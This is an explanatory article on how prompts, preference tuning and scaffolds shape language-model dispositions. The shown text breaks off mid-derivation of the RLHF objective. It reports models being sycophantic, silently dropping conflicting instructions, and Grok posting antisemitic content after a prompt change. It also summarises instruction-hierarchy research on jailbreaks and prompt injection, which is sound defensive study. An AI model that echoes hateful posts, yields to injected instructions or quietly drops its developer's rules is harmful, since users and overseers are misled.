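# How behavioural dispositions are instilled in language models by prompts, preference tuning and external scaffolds

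## What a behavioural disposition is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most chatbots and AI agents run on one. Researchers call a stable tendency in how a model behaves a behavioural disposition. Two models with the same knowledge can have different dispositions. For example, one may check a calculation before returning it, while the other answers every question immediately and in the same firm tone. Developers shape dispositions mainly by placing instructions before the conversation, training the model further, or writing a program that calls the model several times. It is less clear how well the resulting behaviour holds, or whether developers can move behaviour from a prompt or a program into the model itself. Both questions matter most for models small enough to run on a phone, where long instructions and repeated calls use up scarce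 memory, time and battery.

### How a model produces a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, called the context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token, appends it to the context and repeats the step until the response ends. The probabilities depend on the context and on the weights, the millions or billions of learned numbers in the network, which stay fixed once training ends.

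Let x stand for the user's message, c for the rest of the context, y for a response and θ for the weights. The model is a probability distribution over responses, π(y | c, x), that depends on θ. Suppose a user asks which basic sauce goes into a Mornay. A model might put 60% of its probability on responses that name béchamel, the right answer, and 40% on responses that name velouté, a wrong one. The user sees one response sampled from this distribution.

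Each way of shaping behaviour acts on a different part of this expression. A system prompt, the instructions a developer places at the start of the context, changes c but not θ. Training changes θ. A scaffold calls π repeatedly without changing the weights or any single call. For example, one call drafts an answer, another checks the draft for mistakes, and ordinary code decides what to return. Many authors call the scaffold a harness, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes as the layer that handles inputs, passes on tool calls and delivers results.

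The simplest kind of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example responses and adjusts θ so that the model gives them higher probability. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only a small correction to it. The correction is the product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and the thin matrices have an inner dimension (the rank) of 32, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Preference tuning, the other common kind, uses judgements about which of two responses is better.

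To say how far an intervention has moved a model, researchers often use the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. Its value depends on the order of P and Q. If a model hedges 90% of its answers with a system prompt and 50% without it, the divergence of the prompted behaviour from the unprompted is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and that of the unprompted from the prompted is 0.51.

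### Disposition, capability, style and self-description

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, defines a disposition as a stable behavioural tendency that appears across diverse tasks, independently of accuracy on any one of them. Other authors use "propensity" for much the same thing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes propensity, what a system tends to do, from capability, what it can do.

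Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give that contrast a mathematical form. In the standard psychometric model of a test, the chance of success on an item rises with ability t and never falls again:

P(success) = σ(a(t − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

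P(success) = A · σ(a(t − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − t))

The product is a hill-shaped curve. The factor A scales its peak to 1, and after a further adjustment of a for narrow curves, b₁ and b₂ mark the levels of the propensity at which success is about as likely as failure. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that takes too much risk and one that takes too little both miss the best option, even though both can do the arithmetic. The researchers measured four propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They shifted six families of models towards each extreme of each propensity, and their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone.

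Style is harder to separate from disposition, because a disposition often shows in a model's wording. Three models, asked which sauce Mornay is based on, might all wrongly answer velouté. The first states it flatly. The second writes "I may be mistaken, but I think it is velouté", and opens every answer that way, including one about the boiling point of water. The third writes the same sentence, but hedges only on questions where its answers vary when it is asked repeatedly. The second and third models can be told apart only by comparing their answers across many questions. Only the third has a disposition to admit uncertainty, while the second has a verbal habit. A model's description of itself is also distinct from its disposition, since all three might agree with the statement "I tell users when I am unsure".

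### Three tests of a disposition

A tendency counts as a disposition to the degree that it appears on unrelated tasks, persists without the instruction that produced it, and changes with the facts it should respond to.

The largest body of evidence on whether dispositions carry over between tasks comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 published records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. From each record they computed 318 features, such as how often the agent states a plan or how many negations it uses. They used a regression to estimate how much of each feature came from the task and how much from the harness, and subtracted both. Of the 318 features, 179 were reproducible for the same model on the same kind of task. About a third of those did not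 carry over to other kinds of task, even though the threshold was low (an average correlation of 0.3 between tasks). Of the 118 that did, 79 distinguished one model from another.

The remaining 79 reduced to six underlying factors. Four describe wording, which is closer to style than to disposition. The other two, planfulness (repeatedly stating the next step) and deliberation (analysing what has just happened before acting), describe actions. Planfulness correlated with task success at 0.38, so a disposition can correlate with capability even though the two are distinct by definition.

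Whether a disposition carries over from one situation to another also depends on the model's role. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 behavioural patterns and presented them to nine open-weight models in four settings: first-person choices, everyday advice, advice on a task, and tasks to carry out. Within a setting, two halves of the scenarios gave nearly the same profile for a model, with a mean correlation of 0.93. Between settings, the mean correlation fell to 0.76, and individual values ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. A model that advises caution may therefore not be cautious when it carries out a task itself.

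The removal test compares π(y | c, x) with the same model after the developer deletes the instruction from c. If the cooking model stops hedging at once, the tendency belonged to the model and prompt together, which may be adequate for a product that always sends the prompt. The test is stricter than it sounds, because text that isn't an instruction can also steer behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, ran 11 models through behavioural tasks twice, once with a questionnaire earlier in the same conversation and once in a fresh conversation. Scores for implicit bias, measured by word associations, correlated at 0.98 between the two runs. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user's opinion, correlated at −0.02. The models had no instruction to act on the questionnaire, but its presence was enough to change which of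 them gave way and when.

Sadasivan's measurement for the third test closely matches the cooking example. He asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, 100 questions about French cooking and scored each response for both factual content and tone.

| Content | Assertive | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| Wrong | 38 | 4 | 42 |

The model was assertive in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones, so a reader could learn almost nothing from its tone about whether an answer was correct. Because the sample was small, the sampling error on that difference is about six percentage points. A modest real gap could have gone undetected, but not one large enough to make tone a useful warning of wrong answers.

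Researchers disagree about which facts a hedge should track. One proposal is that it should track whether the answer is true, but Yona and colleagues doubt that models can meet that standard. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. It discriminates if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A habitual hedger that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Discrimination is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Yona and colleagues find values of 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. In their simulation, a model at 0.71 had to give up 52% of its correct answers to cut its error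 rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer.

Yona and colleagues propose that a hedge should instead reflect the model's own uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. By this standard, a model that wrongly answers "velouté" every time should do so without hedging. The standard is easier to meet because it depends only on what is inside the model, but it protects the user less. They also warn that a model could imitate this behaviour by learning to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without drawing on its uncertainty at all.

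### Questionnaires, scenarios and judge models

The oldest instrument is the personality questionnaire. The researcher shows the model a statement such as "I am quick to express an opinion", asks it to rate its agreement on a numerical scale, and averages the answers into scores, most often for the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but wording and the order of options affect the results. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also cites findings that answers shift towards socially desirable traits once a model can infer that it is being evaluated.

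Scenarios ask for a decision instead. The fullest example is the work of Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, first released in February 2026. They use "disposition" more narrowly, for tendencies that shape responses in social situations, and study four: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They began with 260 questionnaire statements, kept the 155 that made sense as advice, and had a language model turn each into 16 short requests for help with a dilemma. One option in each dilemma supports the statement and the other opposes it. Three people checked every scenario, and the team kept only those that all three accepted, 2,262 in total. When the researchers deliberately attached the wrong statements to a sample of 100, rejections rose from 8% to 87%, so the checkers were evidently reading. Ten further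 people then chose the better option in each scenario, giving about 23,000 annotations. (The abstract mistakenly gives that as the number of scenarios.)

The team drew 20 free-text responses per scenario from each of 25 models. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided which of the two options each response recommended. This gave a trait-positive rate for each scenario, which is the share of responses that recommended, for example, the empathetic option. The researchers could compare this rate with the share of people who chose the same option.

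When people were evenly split, repeated responses from a single model still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Responses pooled from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, so a user who asks a second assistant will usually get the same answer. When at least 80% of people agreed, even some frontier models gave the opposite answer in 15–20% of cases. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking the trip, although all the annotators favoured waiting.

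Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse. In scenarios with 80–90% human agreement, they often matched the majority at a rate little better than chance. This is a failure of tracking, since a small model may lean towards assertiveness or empathy in general without adjusting to whether the situation calls for it. The group includes several models small enough to run on a phone, but also models with up to 20 billion parameters.

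The prompt told each model to answer in at most two sentences and to recommend exactly one option, because without that instruction most models often replied that both were possible. This limits what we can learn about uncertainty from these numbers. Taubenfeld and colleagues fairly compare the instruction to a user insisting on a clear answer, but a tendency to avoid choosing may also be a disposition, and the prompt suppressed it.

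Judge models make such studies affordable, but their reliability depends on what they are asked to judge. They can easily match a response to one of two written options, and in a check of 100 cases, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the researchers every time. They are less dependable when rating abstract qualities. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and a panel of three judge models rate the same responses. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. Models' own claims to be responsive correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ones. That difference rests on a single test at p = 0.04 and may not hold up, but it is a reason not to use other models to validate models' self-reports. Sadasivan traced an apparent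 gain in self-awareness to a flaw in the judge's prompt, and an apparent gain in coding to a limit that cut outputs short.

### Self-reports against behaviour

Questionnaires are a poor way to measure a model's dispositions because the answers do not reliably predict its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then set them tasks that psychologists use with people: a card game that measures risk-taking, word associations that reveal stereotypes, factual questions with confidence ratings, and moral dilemmas in which the user contradicts the model's first answer. Models gave much steadier questionnaire answers after instruction tuning than before it, and their traits correlated with one another roughly as human traits do. However, only about 24% of the links between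 traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from human studies, close to the 50% expected by chance. The one exception was the largest Qwen model, at 82%.

This test was arguably unfair, because broad traits predict specific acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, and because Han and colleagues put the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. The following year, Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, addressed both points. They replaced the broad items with questions about the task at hand, asking whether the model intended to turn cards carefully in this game rather than whether it was cautious in general. With questions and task in one conversation, the mean correlation on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty rose to 0.40, well within the human range. With Big Five items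 under the same conditions, it was only 0.06 to 0.07.

Much of the improvement depended on keeping the questionnaire in the context. When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the correlation between self-reported and measured sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a positive relation overall. The reply therefore supports self-reports only in a narrow form. Specific questions can predict some behaviour in some models, but a match within one conversation may only show that the model is continuing a text that already contains its answers.

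Contreras tested another possible explanation, that human personality terms do not fit language models. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each to 25 models 30 times. The resulting scales were highly reliable, but their mean correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40 with a wide margin of error. For caution it was −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that quality.

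Studies designed for other purposes also found that models' self-reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between agents' self-reported extraversion and how energetic their manner was at work. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' advice scenarios, all 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. A rating on a seven-point scale and a percentage are not strictly comparable, but the models that reported more of a trait also did not reliably show more of it. This comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so an obviously right answer could not explain the mismatch.

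The gap between self-reports and behaviour matters to anyone who sets a model's behaviour by prompt. When Han and colleagues told models to adopt an agreeable persona, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply but sycophancy barely changed. Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 fuller character descriptions and found that personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. A developer who writes a persona and then asks the model to describe itself will probably get a description of the persona, whether or not the model's advice has changed. These prompts described a character, however. An instruction that names a specific act, such as telling the model to flag any answer it might not repeat, is a different intervention, and developers can only tell whether it works by observing the model's behaviour.

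## System prompts and how they set behaviour

A system prompt is the easiest way to give a model a disposition. It does not change the weights, so its effect depends entirely on how the model processes a few sentences, such as "Tell the user when you are unsure of an answer", while writing each response.

### From a list of messages to a response

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. The model reads only a single sequence of tokens, so a short program called the chat template joins the messages. For each message, it writes a marker that opens the turn and names the role, then the text, then a marker that closes the turn. After the last message, it adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model then writes the text of that turn, and the software stops generation when the model produces the closing marker.

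The system prompt therefore reaches the model as ordinary text near the start of the sequence. Only its position and the markers around it distinguish it from what the user wrote. Some templates enforce the position. Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models, has one that rejects any system message that does not come first, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) note in *Position, Role or Label?*

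Inside the network, each token has a vector of numbers, its activation, which every layer updates. A response token can draw on the system prompt only through attention, the part of a layer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each activation. The token at position t compares its query with the key of each token i up to that point, and the layer turns the comparisons into weights:

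w(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights for each t add up to 1. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to update the activation. When the model is about to name a sauce, its query may match the keys of the instruction about uncertainty. That instruction's values then enter the activation and can make a hedge more likely.

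Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this influence. They ran the same response through a model twice, once with an instruction before it and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When the instruction called for sycophancy, the difference in a middle layer of Llama-3.2-3B was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A prompt therefore acts at particular points in a response. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations, usually adds the same amount at every token and so imitates a prompt poorly.

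Attention gives the model access to an instruction, but the model learns to follow instructions through training. A model trained only to continue web text may respond to a list of instructions by adding more instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations in the chat format, with replies that do what the system message asks, makes the model likely to comply. Preference tuning then strengthens this tendency.

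### Prompting as inference about the author

A popular account of why prompts work starts from the text that models learn from. That text has many kinds of author, and a model can predict the next word better if it can tell which kind is writing. On this view, the model behaves like a mixture:

π(y | c, x) = Σ_a P(a | c, x) · π(y | a, c, x)

Here a stands for a kind of author, and the prompt works by changing P(a | c, x), the probability of each kind. The prompt "You are a careful food historian" makes authors who check their sources more probable. Such authors also tend to admit doubt, so the model may start to hedge even though the prompt doesn't mention hedging. In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist extended the idea to the chatbot itself, arguing that "the assistant" is an underspecified fictional character that the model fills in from pretraining text and later training examples. *Attractor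 States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises this argument.

One objection is that strong evidence about the author often has little effect on a model's output. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old and still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538°C. They also told Qwen-2.5-14B to answer school mathematics problems as a weak student. It got 91% right, compared with 92.5% when it played a strong one. A reader who inferred the author from the weak-student prompt would expect many more mistakes.

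A defender can reply that training has made the helpful assistant so likely from the start that a sentence or two of prompting cannot outweigh it. That may be true, but if the starting probabilities can be adjusted to fit any result, the account predicts very little. It is more useful for explaining why prompts have broad side effects than for predicting whether a particular prompt will work.

### A changed prompt in a deployed product

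Side effects of this kind became public in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI wrote on X on 12 July that the cause was an update to the code around the bot, not the underlying language model. The update had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt and was live for 16 hours.

xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones mattered, and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its usual values and to echo hateful posts from earlier in the same thread. None of the three asks for hatred of anyone. The statement gives no figures from the experiments,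 so outsiders have to take the diagnosis on trust. If it is right, a few general sentences about manner changed the political content of a public product without any change to its weights.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Like any chatbot, Grok received xAI's instructions and strangers' posts in the same sequence of tokens. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that models should learn an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the developer's safety rules, and a prompt injection as text in a web page or other tool output overriding the user's instructions.

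Developers usually teach the ranking by writing or generating conversations in which two sources disagree, then training the model towards the response that obeys the higher-ranked one. The variety of the conflicts matters. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divided tasks into goals and constraints and found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, such as a system prompt that says to translate whatever the user writes, followed by a question from the user. Fine-tuning on such cases made Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B follow the hierarchy better on realistic tasks that were not in the training data.

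*HIPO* (2026) uses constrained reinforcement learning to make the model as useful to the user as possible while keeping its compliance with the system prompt above a required level. According to the paper, the method redirects the model's attention to the system prompt. However, the system prompt's share of attention at the start of a response rose only from 82.2% to 82.7%, so attention may explain little of the improvement. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes another approach, which adds a learned vector for the role to every token so that the model does not have to infer the role from markers. It also cites evidence that just stating the ranking in the prompt does little good.

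### Drift over long conversations

A model may follow its system prompt at first but stop doing so later in a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The models ranged from one with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some conversations a user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for recipes or travel plans. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds, and the researchers asked the model the same test questions at ten points.

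Fidelity to the character declined in both settings, and more steeply when the user had tasks to complete. The models drifted back towards their default behaviour. The number of word patterns found to distinguish persona responses from default ones was 41% lower in the last round than at the start. The persona faded less in larger models, but it faded even in the largest. Every conversation fitted inside the model's context window, so the system prompt remained available throughout.

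In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found large drops in compliance with rules stated by the user. They tested 11 models and simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, using rules from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns.

| Rules given by the user | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
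| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% | 40% |

When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level. Models can therefore follow a recent instruction late in a conversation, even when they have stopped following an older one.

Average compliance with a user's standing rule may hardly change over shorter conversations. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models and found that they satisfied both the rule and the current request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, averaging 62.4% and falling ten points. At each test, the researchers also asked the model to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation. When a model failed the test, it still restated the rule correctly 88.6% of the time.

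The usual explanation for drift away from the system prompt is attention decay. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention to new tokens leaves less for the prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token prompt would receive half of it after 500 tokens of conversation and less than 5% after 10,000. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposes raising the prompt's share s to a power k between 0 and 1, and shrinking the other weights so that the total stays 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30%.

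Zhu and Yuan's finding is evidence against the simplest form of the explanation, that the model can no longer find the instruction. A weaker form is still possible, in which a question about the rule produces attention queries that match the rule's keys but a request for a recipe does not. This is a conjecture, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may also contribute, since training rewards replies that fit what the other party expects.

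Researchers also disagree about whether drift keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. At each turn they measured D, the KL divergence of a model's next-token distribution from that of GPT-4.1, and fitted a line to the changes:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, with an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B this equilibrium was 20.4, or 17.6 when the software restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. The evidence that reminders help is more convincing than the evidence for an equilibrium. Measurement noise alone would make b negative, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one, and one of the two tasks lasted only eight turns. The persona study is better evidence that drift has a limit, because a model that has lost its assigned character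 and returned to the default assistant has little further to drift.

### Conflict with the user

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) found that models usually follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. It tested 32 model configurations on 499 such conflicts, running each five times. In a typical scenario, the system prompt bans a word and the user asks the model to say it. The models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average, and succeeded on 96.6% of comparable requests that involved no conflict. They followed limits on topic and stance most often, in 93.8% of cases, but followed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2%.

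The wording of a rule made a large difference to how often models followed it. On a shared set of scenarios, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time, and the same rule with added clauses against attempts to override it 93.2% of the time. A third version, which also prescribed a particular refusal, scored 85.0%. Models could fail that version by refusing in the wrong way, so the lower score does not mean they broke the original rule more often.

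Across seven experiments and almost 1.9 million replies, Laddha and colleagues found much weaker compliance in 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. In one scenario, the system message asks for field names in one style of capitalisation and a later message asks for another. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 6–17% followed the system message on Qwen 3 models, 12–42% on Qwen 3.5, and 63% and 76% on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Size made little difference within Qwen 3. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model followed the system message in 9% of conflicts and the largest in 6%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank its instructions, which may explain much of its higher rates, although the model families also differ in chat format and other training.

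The gap between the two studies probably comes partly from their different definitions of conflict. McCauley and colleagues had users ask for things that the system prompt prohibited. The instructions in the capitalisation example only differ, and a model could reasonably read the later one as a correction.

Even so, Laddha and colleagues give developers a reason to distrust the system role. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model was less likely to follow an instruction at the start over a conflicting one when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The system message also held the tool descriptions, which may have affected the result. At most 3% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so users would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

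### Too many instructions

Real system prompts often contain dozens of rules. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all the rules in a set of ten 60% of the time and in a set of twenty 36% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which adding instructions lowers success on the full set more consistently than success on single instructions.

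Models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in a text. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a threshold and then fell sharply. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on tasks that combine many rules with several turns of conversation. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every rule in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Leading models score close to the maximum on older tests, which have only a single turn.

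Some of the loss comes from rules that make one another harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that limits a response's word count, sentence count and sentence length, where any two limits are easier to meet than all three. The authors found that pairs of instructions interfered with each other more in longer prompts, but they think the number of instructions also has a separate effect.

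Developers can recover part of the loss by reorganising the prompt. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tests using a single model call to group related rules, merge duplicates and state which rule takes priority when two conflict. This helps weaker models most, perhaps because stronger ones can already infer the structure. A developer could run the rewrite once on a large model and ship the resulting prompt to phones. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt is even simpler. It makes the prompt longer, but *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that it often brings compliance back to 90–100%.

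### Adjusting the strength of a prompt

Rewording changes what a prompt asks for, but gives no direct control over how strongly the model responds. Dong and colleagues published a method for this in January 2026. At each step the model computes logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. Their software computes them once with the developer's system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def). It then samples from

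softmax(z_sys + α · (z_sys − z_def))

After the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to p_sys^(1+α) / p_def^α. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and larger values exaggerate whatever the system prompt changed. For example, a response might open with either a hedge or a flat statement, and a system prompt might raise the chance of a hedge from 20% to 60%. With α = 1, the hedge has a weight of 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8 and the flat statement has a weight of 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2, so the chance of a hedge rises to 90%.

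The researchers tried contrastive decoding on five open models. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions about length and format, α = 1 raised strict accuracy in all five. They report an average gain of 5.2 points, but the average calculated from their published scores is 3.1, and most of that comes from a gain of 8.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no adjustment. The method had a stronger effect on behaviour that runs against the assistant's training. At α = 2, the share of problems Qwen-2.5-14B solved as a "weak student" fell from 91% to 11%, though its score as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

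A further test gave each model a specialist role and asked it to refuse unrelated questions, some of them disguised to look relevant. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Setting | Answers questions within its role | Refuses unrelated questions | Refuses disguised unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| α = 1, default prompt as contrast | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
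| α = 2, default prompt as contrast | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| α = 3, "overly helpful" prompt as contrast | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

Dong and colleagues write that models kept answering legitimate questions as α rose, but acceptance fell in all five when the default prompt was the contrast. The last row avoids most of that drop. Its second prompt describes the fault to suppress, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. However, disguised questions get through almost as easily as before. The method also needs access to the logits and roughly doubles the computation for each token, which is a serious drawback on a phone.

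### What a prompt costs in memory

Attention needs the keys and values of every earlier token. Software keeps them in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. For a model in which every layer attends to the whole context, the size of the cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 covers keys and values. Each layer stores several sets of them per token, called heads, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each vector. The published configuration of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Laddha and colleagues' study, has 28 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, a 2,000-token system prompt takes

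2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2,000 × 2 = 229,376,000 bytes

or about 229 MB. The weights of the same model take about 300 MB if the developer compresses them to four bits each, so the prompt needs about three-quarters as much memory as the model. Architecture matters a great deal here. Llama-3.2-1B has more parameters but only 16 layers and a head dimension of 64, and the same prompt takes 66 MB.

A phone can save the cache for a fixed system prompt and reuse it in every conversation, which avoids processing the 2,000 tokens again and saves time and battery. This does not save memory during a conversation, because the model still uses the cached keys and values to generate each token. Storing them at one byte per number would cut their size from 229 MB to 115 MB. Contrastive decoding uses more memory because it needs a second cache for the other prompt and its copy of the conversation. Only a shorter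 prompt, or training that builds the prompt's effect into the weights, reduces the number of prompt tokens that must be cached.

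## Preference tuning by RLHF and DPO

Preference tuning builds a tendency into the weights, so the tendency takes up no context and adds no computation to a response. The developer only needs to find out which of two responses is better, rather than write ideal ones. This suits dispositions, because many people can recognise a well-placed hedge even if they could not say how often a model should hedge. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the same assumption about how people compare responses and, in theory, have the same solution.

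### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a rater reads two answers to the Mornay question, one hedged and one flat, and picks the hedged one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

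Here σ is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons reveal only relative rewards. The model also assumes that all raters share one reward scale. If half the raters always pick the hedge and the other half never do, the fitted gap is zero.

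The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. For a pair in which y_w won and y_l lost, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

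*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed on a pair only 72.6% of the time, so any single comparison is noisy. Even so, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of cases.

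### Reward minus a penalty for moving

The next step trains the language model to earn high rewards. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

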